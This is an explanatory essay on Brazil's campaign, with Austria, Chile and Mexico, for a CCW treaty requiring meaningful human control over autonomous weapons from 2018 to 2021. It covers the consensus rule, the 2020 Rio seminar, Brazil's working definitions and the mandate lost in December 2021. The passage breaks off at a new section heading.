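# Brazil's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

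## The Geneva talks and the 2018 treaty proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile

Brazil wants a treaty that keeps people in control of weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves. In 2018, together with Austria and Chile, it first proposed negotiations in Geneva at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty through which governments restrict or ban particular kinds of weapon. Its core demand has changed little since. In a 2025 statement, Brazil said that the use of force "must always be subject to meaningful human control and oversight", and that nobody may hand accountability for life-and-death decisions to an algorithm. It was also still urging the CCW's members to move towards negotiations (Brazil, 2025).

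### The weapons and the rules they strain

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Diplomats at the CCW call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, and refer to selecting and attacking targets as their "critical functions". The debate in Geneva is mainly about these functions rather than steering, which many weapons do by themselves.

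One delegation at the 2018 talks gave the example of an anti-tank artillery round, which appears in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The gun crew makes the last human decision when it chooses the target area. The warhead then releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan a circle 200 metres across. Each munition attacks if its sensors detect a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can abort the attack after the munitions are released. The round had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries.

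Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, are hard to follow with such a weapon. Distinction requires an attacker to tell soldiers and military equipment from civilians and their property, and a sensor that matches heat and radar signatures may mistake a bus for a tank. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone has to weigh the two, and the answer can change after launch if a family walks into the area. Precaution requires the attacker to check the target and call off the attack if the target is the wrong one, but the attacker cannot stop a munition that accepts no commands after launch.

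In defense of these weapons, the delegate who presented the artillery round argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead, and a commander can apply all three rules when deciding where and when to fire. This defense is fairly good when the weapon searches a small area briefly, but it weakens as the area grows and the search lengthens.

Brazil and others want to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. The chair of the 2018 talks, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, listed the competing terms in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018): four verbs (such as "ensuring" and "preserving"), six qualifiers ranging from "substantive" to "minimum indispensable extent of", and eight nouns, including control, judgment and supervision. These can be combined into 192 phrases. Some delegations did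 specify what the idea involves. On one account, control over the use of a weapon means that the operator can understand the situation and can override the machine at least while it selects and engages a target, which is not possible with an artillery round.

### How the CCW makes rules, and how one state can stop it

Almost all of the CCW's rules about weapons are in its protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, described the CCW as a "chapeau" convention with five annexed protocols. A state that joins the convention, known as a High Contracting Party, chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that consented to it.

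Before writing a protocol, the parties usually refer the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is a meeting of government delegations open to all parties. The GGE on autonomous weapons first met in 2017. The parties decide its mandate at their own meetings, including what the group may do, for how long and towards what result. For Brazil's campaign, the most important point is whether the mandate is to discuss or to negotiate. A group with a discussion mandate can finish with a report and recommendations, but the parties have to take another decision before it can produce a draft treaty.

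They take that decision by consensus, which in CCW practice means that it passes only if no party objects. The GGE's terms for 2018 applied the same rule to its work and its report. A proposal to negotiate therefore had to pass both the GGE and the parties' annual meeting, and a single objection at either would block it. A government that would never sign a treaty on autonomous weapons, and would owe nothing under it because parties are free to decline a protocol, can still prevent the others from drafting one inside the CCW.

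### Brazil before 2018

Brazil took part in all three informal CCW meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016. Its ambassador, Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, chaired the session on ethical and sociological questions at the first, and in December 2016 Brazil supported the creation of the GGE. However, it had not called for a ban. On 26 April 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote to Brazil's foreign minister, Aloysio Nunes, urging Brazil to join the nineteen states that had. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, also asked for Brazil's position on human control over the critical functions of weapons, a phrase Brazil used in its own proposal sixteen months later.

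Half of the letter was about money. Brazil was the CCW's largest debtor at the time. It owed $238,906, or 42 per cent of members' unpaid dues, and had last paid in 2010. The shortfall threatened one of the two GGE sessions that the parties had planned for 2017, and the group met only once that year, in November.

At the November session, some delegations wanted to confine the talks to future technologies. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected and asked the group to consider all emerging technologies with some degree of autonomy, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Limiting the talks to machines that nobody has built would exclude weapons like the artillery round and most of the evidence about how people work with autonomous functions.

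In its account of the next session, in April 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed Brazil, Austria and Chile among 26 states in favour of a ban, so Brazil had changed its position at some point in the intervening year. Allison Pytlak (2018) reported in *One coin, two sides* that Brazil told the session it saw distinct groups forming, including one that supported a binding instrument and another that welcomed deeper discussion but did not accept that autonomous weapons exist or ever will.

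Brazil sought the treaty at the CCW even though the sceptics have a veto there. Its record on cluster munitions suggests that it has long preferred this forum. Explaining an abstention at the UN, Brazil (2023) recalled that it had worked for a CCW protocol that would gradually ban those weapons and had stayed out of the "Oslo Process", the separate negotiations that produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. In October 2018, it praised the CCW for its wide membership and flexible framework.

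### The proposal of August 2018

In 2018, Brazil submitted its own paper, "Areas of Convergence on LAWS". With Austria and Chile, it also submitted a "Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-binding Instrument" addressing the legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns that the weapons raise.

The two Brazilian papers date from August 2018, although UN listings give different dates. The GGE's official report lists them among the documents of the session of 27–31 August, under the symbols CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.12 and WP.14, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also has them under August. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, catalogues the same papers as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.5 and WP.7 and dates both to 8 April 2018, the day before the April session opened. That date is almost certainly a placeholder, because UNODA also gives it to papers that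 Britain, France and the United States submitted for August.

The operative part of the joint proposal is one sentence long. Under it, the parties' 2018 meeting would set up an open-ended GGE "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument" whose purpose would be "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions in lethal autonomous weapons systems". The sentence sets no deadline and defines no terms. It also doesn't use the word "prohibit", although the campaign was counting all three sponsors as supporters of a ban.

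The 2018 proposal had almost the same title as a paper on cluster munitions that Austria and five other states submitted to the CCW in October 2006, reprinted in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* (2006). The CCW did not take up that mandate, and the Oslo Process followed. Austria therefore knew from experience that such a request could fail and that its sponsors could then pursue a treaty outside the CCW.

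The ten "possible guiding principles" that the GGE adopted show how far governments had converged by the end of August. They affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans must retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that such systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, CCW measures should not hamper civilian technology, and the CCW is an appropriate forum for the issue. None of the ten obliges a state to keep human control over the selection and attack of targets, and the group adopted all of them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Delegations generally agreed that human control was the core concept, and the three sponsors wanted to make it an obligation.

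### Whether a duty of control amounts to a ban

Brazil proposed an instrument that would require states to always maintain meaningful human control over weapons, rather than one that would ban weapons without it. Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch (2018) at the August session, argued that the two approaches differ only in form, since such a requirement is "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack ...". In a report of the same year, Human Rights Watch called the requirement the "equivalent" of a ban.

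"Every weapon must be under control" and "no weapon may be out of control" are logically the same rule. Brazil's diplomats seemed comfortable using both forms, judging by the extracts in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018). On 10 October, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, Brazil described the proposal as a "positive obligation" concerning human control. On 29 October, in the same committee, it said the aim was to "outlaw any weapon system that lacks human control".

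The two rules are less equivalent in practice, partly because they cover different conduct. People exercise control when they use a weapon, so a government could develop and stockpile a system capable of running without it, promise to keep an operator in charge, and plausibly claim to honour the duty. A ban on development and production would apply much earlier. Docherty seems to have recognised this difference, since she ended by asking for an instrument that would both secure control and prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The proposed mandate would, however, have allowed negotiators to write a duty of control that also covered design.

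The two rules may also cover different weapons. The campaign objected to weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. The artillery round does this, so a ban in those terms would cover it. Under a duty of control, whether the round was allowed would depend on whether choosing a patch of ground counts as "meaningful" control. Brazil's formula thus shifts the dispute from the definition of an autonomous weapon to the definition of control. This helps diplomatically, because opponents of a ban kept pointing out that the weapon had not been defined. Finland, for example, told the General Assembly committee in October that states should not ban LAWS before agreeing on their characteristics. But the effect of the mandate's wording still depends partly on how LAWS are defined. Ray Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, says most states define fully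 autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control. If LAWS are defined that way, ensuring control over them abolishes them, whereas under a wider definition the same wording would only regulate them.

Campaigners later asked for more than a duty of control can provide. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants states to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons and also to agree rules on meaningful human control. An anti-personnel system with an attentive operator might satisfy the duty but would still break the ban. Human Rights Watch was therefore right about the use of uncontrolled weapons, provided that everyone means the same thing by control, but it claimed too much about the rest.

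### The Franco-German alternative and the outcome

In November 2017, France and Germany had proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty. Governments would affirm that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and should keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct, confidence-building measures and a mechanism for reviewing new technology could follow. The proposal was close in substance to what Brazil wanted, but a declaration creates no legal obligation that other states could invoke if a government broke its word.

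By April 2018 Belgium, Bulgaria and Luxembourg had backed the declaration, and Italy had shown interest. Pytlak also noted that Argentina saw it as a "short-term option". German officials called it a first step, and some delegations at the GGE also saw it as a step towards a protocol. The campaign considered it insufficient, and the European Parliament in effect agreed. According to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the parliament voted by an 82 per cent majority for work towards negotiations on a binding prohibition. The same resolution also asked for a common European position that ensured meaningful human control over the critical functions.

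Governments that refused a treaty also opposed a softer instrument, a declaration. In April the United States had already opposed negotiating any legally or politically binding document because it considered existing IHL sufficient. Russia doubted the value of discussing something so speculative. Acheson reported that in August Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States blocked everything beyond further discussion, calling action "premature". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* (2018) names the same five and adds that they opposed both the treaty and the declaration. Germany had also suggested keeping the existing mandate but directing the group towards "agreeing options for an Outcome Document", which the group did not recommend either.

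According to the campaign, most of the 88 participating states supported a binding instrument, including the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of African states. That count comes from advocates and relies on statements that blocs made for all their members. The official report refers only to "some" and "other" delegations. The five were not the only states with doubts about a treaty. Britain had said in April that it did not support a pre-emptive ban and that national reviews of new weapons were sufficient. No source disputes that many states supported a binding instrument, but under the consensus rule their number made no difference.

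The five also wanted the group to explore the possible "benefits" of autonomous weapons. As an example, one delegation described an underwater vessel under development that would compare sonar readings with a ship registry and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it recognised a civilian ship. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico kept the word "benefits" out of the guiding principles by repeatedly refusing to accept it. The idea remained, in less explicit wording, in a principle that states should consider using such technologies "in upholding compliance with IHL".

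The session ended after 1 a.m. on 1 September with a recommendation that the GGE meet for ten days in 2019 on its existing terms. Supporters of a treaty had begun to consider other forums publicly. Acheson asked whether the UN General Assembly might serve better, and Liechtenstein told the Assembly's disarmament committee in October that the resistance of very few states should not stop the large majority from setting new standards. Brazil restated its case for a CCW mandate in the same committee.

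At their annual meeting in November, the parties again left the GGE without a mandate to negotiate. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they also cut the group's meeting time for 2019 from ten days to seven at Russia's insistence.

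## The 2020 Rio seminar and Brazil's case for human control

In 2019 the GGE kept its ten guiding principles and added an eleventh, on "human-machine interaction". Under the new principle, this interaction may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The principle does not include the word "control". The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November and gave the group two more years to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty, the Human Rights Watch lawyer, called the phrase intentionally vague, since it could mean a treaty or a set of voluntary practices. Delegations also did not agree that new law was needed. According to the UNODA (2019) summary of the 2019 session, some thought the technology could pose challenges for IHL, while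 others considered current IHL sufficient.

The group's new chair, the Latvian ambassador Janis Karklins, asked governments how they would put the principles into practice nationally, hoping that their answers would overlap enough to suggest a framework. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) quoted his request in its reply. In February 2020 Brazil held a seminar in Rio de Janeiro, where its diplomats heard most of the objections they would have to answer. It sent two working papers that August.

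### The seminar at the Naval War College

Brazil's foreign ministry organised the seminar of 20 February 2020 with its public foundation, the Alexandre de Gusmão Foundation (FUNAG), and the navy, which hosted it at the Naval War College. FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* contains nearly all the talks and both working papers. The seminar's stated purpose was to let delegations exchange views informally before the GGE's 2020 sessions and the CCW's 2021 review conference. Other governments planned similar events. *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (Geyer and Acheson, 2020) reported that Germany held an online forum on 1–2 April, by which time the pandemic had made the GGE's schedule uncertain.

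The morning panel, on human control, had speakers from the American and Japanese governments, a German research institute, a Brazilian university and Article 36, a British group in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the afternoon, officials from Russia, Germany and Austria joined Docherty and the Red Cross to debate whether the CCW needed a new protocol. A Chilean diplomat moderated, so all three sponsors of the 2018 proposal took part. The last panel, on strategy, had a Pentagon lawyer, a Chinese diplomat, a researcher from SIPRI and the head of Brazil's defence industry association. The programme also listed Vice-Admiral Alfredo Muradas, the Brazilian navy's director of weapons systems.

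Human Rights Watch found "widespread recognition" at Rio that states should focus on human control. The speakers agreed on that focus, but several doubted that "control" was the right word or that the issue needed a treaty.

### Candeas's argument against waiting

Alessandro Candeas, the ambassador who ran the foreign ministry's defence department, opened by arguing that governments should regulate autonomous weapons before the weapons were finished. Governments regulated nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines after armies already had them. He thought this would fail with machines that learn and reprogram themselves, because the technology would develop too quickly for any government that waited: "when we finally see it, it will be too late". He said the debate would be irrelevant if states had not agreed on rules by the end of the decade.

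He told the audience that "our purpose here is not to rule out autonomous weapons", although two years earlier campaigners had counted Brazil among the supporters of a ban. Brazil wanted to bring the weapons under *jus in bello*, another name for IHL, which leaves states free to use force and seek strategic advantages. He added that armed forces also benefit from predictable rules.

The history Candeas cited doesn't quite support him, because governments banned chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines after wide use, so late regulation is at least possible. Thomas Hajnoczi, the Austrian speaker, had a better precedent in the CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted pre-emptively. Candeas also said that autonomous weapons had "not yet been deployed in armed conflicts, luckily". But earlier in the same session, Admiral Alvaro Monteiro of the Brazilian navy had called their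 deployment a reality "in some specific cases". A UN expert panel later reported the use of the Kargu-2 attack drone in Libya in 2020, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article published by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI. Candeas's claim holds only if "autonomous" means something close to "self-learning", and Brazil's definitions in August were inconsistent on this point.

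### The American and Russian objections

Amanda Wall, a lawyer at the US State Department, argued that the phrase "human control" treats a means as an end. In the American view, the end is for a weapon to do what its commander and operator intend, and control is one way to achieve this, sometimes a poor one. She described a US Air Force system that carries out the pilot's intentions by briefly taking control of an aircraft about to hit the ground. Conversely, an operator who reflexively follows a machine's recommendation to press a button has control but exercises no judgment. Wall also complained that the GGE had almost as many descriptions of control as delegations.

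Wall instead described American practice. Under a 2012 Pentagon directive, engineers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, trained operators must be able to understand the interface and switch functions on and off, and senior officials must review novel systems before development and again before fielding. She hoped her listeners would think this sounded a lot like meaningful human control.

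Her aircraft example works because the pilot's intention is known in advance and does not change. A commander's intention towards a target may change, and Wall recognised that an attack on an authorised target can become "unintended" if circumstances alter before the strike. But a new decision has no effect if it is not transmitted to the weapon, so somebody must either be able to stop the weapon after launch or have confined it to a time and place in which little can change. Both are forms of control, so the American standard requires much of what Brazil was asking for. The larger disagreement was over whether to make it a treaty obligation.

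Konstantin Vorontsov, of the Russian foreign ministry, saw no need for new law. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions already requires proportionality and precaution, and its Article 36 obliges states to check whether new weapons are legal. Vorontsov wanted more states to join the protocol. He rejected both a treaty and a moratorium, considered even a code of conduct premature, and asked the GGE to agree on a definition first. But he accepted that human control is "fundamental" and that the person who programs or orders the use of an autonomous weapon should take responsibility for it.

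Hajnoczi answered that Article 36 gives no clear standard. Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same one. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) came closer to Russia's position. In the ICRC's view, existing law already forbids autonomous weapons that are unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space, but it does not settle how much supervision or predictability is enough. She gave the example of a weapon programmed to strike bridges. A bridge is a lawful target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action at the time and its destruction offers a definite military advantage, and no sensor can determine either from the bridge's shape.

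Russia could accept all of Lawand's analysis and reply that commanders should just apply existing law. But governments interpret that law differently and have no agreed minimum standard, and the case for a protocol rests on that. Vorontsov's remedy would not have set such a standard for every major military power either, because the United States, as Karl Chang of the US Defense Department mentioned, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, although it does review its weapons.

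China's representative, Chen Yongcan, backed a short protocol modelled on the blinding lasers ban, once states had agreed on a definition. He said no party was willing to develop weapons "completely out of human control". A protocol confined to those weapons would therefore restrict China little. Germany's Michael Biontino wanted states to renounce weapons without human control, but not to prohibit highly autonomous weapons in general. Japan said it would not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its delegate, Yokoyama Daiki, warned against fixing the degree of human involvement while the technology was still developing.

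### Control, judgment and intent

Brazil submitted a roadmap towards a treaty on 6 August 2020 (WP.3) and a paper of working definitions on 19 August (WP.4). In the definitions paper, Brazil directly addressed the American objection. It argued that the cornerstone of the GGE's work should be the "objective" notion of control rather than "subjective" concepts such as judgment and intent. Control concerns how the weapon operates, including its interface and its mode, which ranges from "off" and "manual" to "semi-auto" and "auto". Judgment is the discernment of commanders and operators, which depends on doctrine, training and the combat situation. An investigator can more easily establish which mode a weapon was in than what its commander was thinking.

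Brazil's main argument against relying on intent was that the machine may not do what people intend. It drew on the work of Bianca Ximenes, Diego Salcedo and Geber Ramalho, computer scientists at the Federal University of Pernambuco who had contributed to the seminar. They described AI as a further "layer of abstraction" on top of ordinary programming. The programmer sets goals or supplies examples, and the software works out the rest, which makes programming easier but gives the programmer less control. Brazil repeated this point in its paper and added that the operator has even less control. It concluded that people must keep the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate, because a commander's good intentions cannot correct a weapon that has stopped following them.

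This is a fair reply to Wall, who relied mainly on testing and training to keep such departures rare. The claim that control is objective is weaker. A mode setting is objective, but an investigator can learn little from it about whether control was meaningful. Wall's operator who presses the button by reflex would pass the test, since the weapon was in semi-automatic mode and a human pressed the button. To find fault, the investigator would have to ask whether the operator understood the situation and had time to think, which is a question about judgment. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is also a judgment, and control matters largely because it lets a person act on such judgments.

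Brazil partly conceded this. In the same paper, it called the two concepts "necessarily interlinked" but described control as the "sole concept" capable of assuring responsible use. Candeas had asked for both control and judgment in February, and by 2025 Brazil was endorsing "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Which weapons the definitions cover

Brazil urged the GGE to adopt a definition from the ICRC and SIPRI: a weapon that "once activated can select and attack targets without human intervention". It then proposed "a more comprehensive definition" that added a description of an "intelligent" weapon that can recognise patterns in combat and learn to make decisions about identifying, tracking and engaging targets, using uploaded databases, "acquired experiences" and its own calculations.

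Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds something to attack. The crew has loaded it with the signature of one type of enemy air-defence radar and set it to search an area ten kilometres square for two hours. The munition compares every signal it receives with the stored signature. After ninety minutes it finds a match and dives at a radar that the crew did not specifically choose.

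The ICRC-SIPRI definition plainly covers the munition, but Brazil's addition may not, because the munition recognises a fixed signature and does not learn. A government that wanted to keep such weapons outside a treaty could argue that only learning systems count. Brazil probably meant the short definition to set the boundary and the longer one to describe the most worrying weapons inside it, but it is unclear from the text whether a weapon has to meet both.

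The omission would matter because the danger in this example does not come from learning. In ninety minutes the enemy could move the radar next to a hospital, or a civilian aircraft with a similar radar could cross the area. Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes of Article 36 called objects like this aircraft "remainder objects", meaning things that fit a weapon's target profile but are not what the user wanted to hit. They estimated that the two munitions in a BONUS anti-tank shell search about 32,000 square metres for a short time. The area in the example is some 3,000 times larger. Brazil mentioned that the environment may change after activation, but it gave much more space to machines that bypass human instructions, an argument that does not apply to the simple munition.

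### Defensive and offensive use

Brazil wanted the degree of human control to depend on how a weapon was used. When missiles are incoming, operators have too little time to approve each shot, so Brazil accepted that the weapon must perform some critical functions autonomously and that "greater flexibility may be granted". In offensive operations, it wanted more human control and only limited autonomy, especially in populated areas.

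The distinction is politically shrewd, since many armed forces own missile defences and would refuse a treaty that outlawed them. It is less convincing as a legal test, because Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", and the rules on protecting civilians are the same for both. It can also be hard to tell offence from defence. The loitering munition attacks a radar in enemy territory, but the crew may have launched it to protect its own aircraft.

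Missile defence is comparatively easy to justify because of what it targets and how it is used, rather than because it is defensive. According to Lawand, these systems typically fire only at objects with a specific radar signature, trajectory and speed. Crews supervise them constantly and tend to keep them away from civilian airspace. A sentry gun on a border is also defensive, but it may fire at any person its sensors detect. Brazil's wording gives some protection against such uses, because it justified the flexibility by lack of time and the need to protect people, and a sentry gun often meets neither condition. Rules about the kind of target, the time and the place would separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones more accurately than the word "defensive".

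### What the supervisor's password secures

Accountability was Brazil's other main reason for insisting on control. It argued that a chain of command cannot outsource compliance with IHL to machines, and that states must be able to trace the causal link between a person's conduct and a violation. Its one concrete proposal was to require the supervisor's password before a weapon switches from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode.

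With the loitering munition, a password would record that a particular officer authorised autonomous operation at a particular time. It would also keep unauthorised people from doing so and force the officer to take a deliberate step. This is useful because otherwise everybody in the chain could deny having made the decision. But the password would not let the officer control which radar the munition strikes ninety minutes later. For that, somebody would need a communications link and the ability to call off the dive, or limits on area and duration tight enough to make the result foreseeable. Brazil asked for a power to override elsewhere in the paper, and the password would be much more useful combined with it.

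The record alone would not settle who is to blame, either. Docherty argued at Rio that a commander who uses such a weapon intending to commit a crime could be found guilty, but that it would be legally difficult, and arguably unfair, to punish an operator for what nobody could foresee. Brazil wanted liability to extend to recklessness and negligence, which would narrow this gap in liability. But to prove negligence, a court would have to know what the officer knew about the search area, the stored signature and how often the weapon makes mistakes. Minor and Moyes pointed out that an anti-personnel weapon with a known error rate of 10 per cent will certainly kill the wrong people one time in ten. An officer who had seen that figure before entering the password could hardly claim that such a death was unforeseeable.

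Roberto Gallo, the president of Brazil's defence industry association, and Thiago Carneiro, who headed the foreign ministry's division for defence products, warned of a different problem, that a foreign supplier could hide a "kill switch" in an exported weapon to disable it, or a "switch to kill" to turn it against its owner. A password at the console would not stop someone who got in by a hidden route, and an officer would then be logged as responsible for an attack that someone else had redirected. Gallo and Carneiro concluded that Brazil needed a stronger arms industry, which is somewhat at odds with its campaign for restraint.

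### The roadmap to a protocol

In the roadmap, Brazil tried to turn the eleven guiding principles into a programme of work. The principles cover law, responsibility and human-machine interaction. They also call for risk assessment and safeguards against theft and hacking, and caution against treating machines as if they were human.

Brazil proposed four "paths". Under the first, governments would share their national rules, including rules of engagement and procedures for legal review. Under the second, a network of legal experts, with the UN's disarmament research institute as its hub, would look for gaps in the law and report to the GGE. Under the third, officials, companies, scientists and soldiers would meet at conferences to discuss certification, procurement and IHL benchmarks for AI engineers. Here Brazil cited the Rio seminar for the idea that codes of conduct, market rules and software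 design can regulate weapons alongside law. Under the fourth, foreign and science ministries would name contact points, and regional defence meetings would discuss the subject and issue political declarations. Each path addressed several principles, and all four addressed human-machine interaction and accountability.

The United States also wanted much of this work. At Rio, Chang had recommended that the GGE clarify what IHL requires, collect good practices, compare weapons reviews and assess risks. Washington considered these results worthwhile in themselves, whereas Brazil wanted them to build enough confidence for a treaty. An opponent could therefore follow all four paths and stop short of a treaty, and the roadmap contained no deadline or trigger to prevent this. This fits badly with Brazil's warning, in the same paper, that the speed of weaponisation leaves no room for "long years hesitating".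 Brazil also declared existing IHL insufficient while asking the legal network to identify "possible gaps" in it. That was a reasonable way to involve sceptics, but it left Vorontsov's objection largely unanswered.

The protocol at the end of the roadmap would contain much more than the single duty in the 2018 proposal. Brazil suggested a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, specific obligations on the critical functions, and a ban on producing and using certain categories of AI weapon. It also suggested provisions for verification, transparency, enforcement and help with national implementation, along with review meetings that could update the rules as the technology changed.

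Brazil's outline closely resembles the treaty that Docherty presented at Rio, which also combined a general obligation, prohibitions and positive duties. But Docherty named the weapons she wanted to ban, which were those that always operate without meaningful human control and, possibly, those that use data such as weight, heat or sound to represent people as targets. Brazil would choose the categories of weapons to ban based on "ethical and moral considerations" but named none. Docherty was also willing to take the treaty outside the CCW, while Brazil asked only for a CCW protocol.

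Verification would probably be the hardest part of the treaty to write. Biontino noted that the GGE had barely discussed it, and Chang explained one difficulty. The US military classes a missile as semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank the operator has identified, but as autonomous if the operator sends the same missile to loiter over an area and find a tank itself. An inspector could not tell the difference by examining the missile. Records of use, such as the log a password creates, would be better evidence, but armed forces are reluctant to share them.

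In addition to Brazil's own papers, Reaching Critical Will lists a joint commentary on the guiding principles by Brazil and eight other states, including Australia, Chile, Germany and Mexico. Before the GGE's September session, Karklins drew six areas of agreement from the written contributions. SIPRI reported that one of these was that states still had to determine the type and extent of human involvement, which Brazil had tried to do in August. In September, the United States (2020) asked for "more focused discussions with legal experts" on its own scenarios for applying existing IHL.

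Russia stayed away from the hybrid session and afterwards insisted that it had "no official status". According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the annual meeting in November, and the parties did not agree on a new programme of work until April 2021.

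## Work with Latin American states and the chairmanship, 2021–2023

The programme of work agreed in April 2021 left the GGE eight months to produce recommendations for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December. Brazil wrote its contribution with Mexico and with Chile, which had been its partner in 2018. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) dates the joint paper to June and gives a title beginning "Elements for a Future Normative Framework Conducive to a Legally Binding Instrument". The words "conducive to" made this a softer request than Brazil's in 2018, when it wanted a mandate to negotiate the instrument itself. The new wording fitted the GGE's existing task of recommending a "normative and operational framework", and it allowed the three states to describe the contents of a treaty without first winning permission to negotiate one.

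### What the three states wanted to prohibit

They formally introduced the paper on 5 August and generally spoke as a group at the September session. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that at that session they called for prohibitions on autonomous weapons that make life-and-death decisions, lack human control, prevent anyone from attributing responsibility, or are too complex for a human to understand or explain. Brazil's 2020 roadmap had proposed banning certain categories of weapon without naming them.

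Brazil's position changed most on accountability. In 2020, its one concrete safeguard was the supervisor's password. Under the 2021 position, a weapon that left investigators unable to assign responsibility would be illegal in itself, whatever records its crew kept. The ban on weapons whose behavior cannot be explained supports this rule, because a court can hardly judge whether a commander was negligent if no expert can explain why the weapon struck. The phrase "life-and-death decisions" is much harder to apply. A loitering munition that hunts for radars may kill the radar's crew, so it arguably makes such a decision whenever it attacks. But a government could reply that the commander made the decision at launch, and under that reading the phrase would prohibit almost nothing.

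The three states also answered Russia more directly. In 2020 Brazil had asked legal experts to look for gaps in existing law, and its group now said that one gap was the absence of meaningful human control as a concept. The three states put human rights law beside IHL at "the core" of the GGE's work. With Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, they added that governments should ask both whether they can lawfully use a weapon and whether they ought to, and the view that existing IHL is sufficient does not answer the second question.

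In August 2022 Chile and Mexico, two of the joint paper's three sponsors, developed it into a draft instrument, *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022). Brazil did not sponsor the draft, but it is the most detailed treaty outline to come out of the partnership. It refers to weapons with "autonomous functionalities" without defining autonomous weapons, and it calls for technology-neutral rules. This avoids the problem in Brazil's 2020 definition of whether only weapons that learn count as autonomous.

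The draft would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons if humans cannot control them, if nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects, or if they cannot comply with international humanitarian law. For other autonomous weapons, an operator would have to ensure limits on where and for how long the weapon operates, understand the situation well enough to approve the operation, supervise constantly, and be able to interrupt and deactivate the weapon. The weapon could not change its mission parameters without human validation. States would also need the means to investigate, prosecute and punish violations.

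Under these duties, the crew of the loitering munition that searches for ninety minutes would have to watch it throughout and be able to call off the dive. The artillery round from the 2018 talks would probably not comply, because nobody can stop its munitions after release. But parts of the draft are too strict to work. National reviewers would have to refuse any weapon if there might be "less than full certainty" about its performance, use and limits, a standard that no weapon relying on sensors could meet. The draft also has no exception for missile defence, for which Brazil had wanted "greater flexibility" in 2020.

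### The mandate lost in December 2021

From 2 to 8 December, the GGE held its last session before the Review Conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists about twenty joint interventions by Brazil, Chile and Mexico, with at least one on each of the five days. The delegations took turns delivering them, and Brazil spoke only once on its own.

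The states seeking a treaty came close to getting a mandate. The draft report proposed a new GGE in 2022 that would "negotiate an instrument", without specifying that the instrument should be binding. On the last day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), a small group of states, including the United States, Britain, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to remove the proposal and the rest of the draft's substance. The GGE sent the Review Conference no recommendation on a future mandate.

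At the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) counted 40 countries in favour of new international law, including Brazil and at least thirteen other Latin American states. The count also included China, which supported only a ban on use. On 16 December, Acheson (2021) reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that closed-door consultations had produced a compromise without a negotiating mandate. The parties gave the GGE ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account "the example of existing protocols".

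The reference to protocols was a small gain for the treaty's supporters, who could now submit complete drafts as part of the group's normal work. Eleven states, seven of them Latin American, submitted one the next year, titled "Draft Protocol VI".

### Damico's first year as chair

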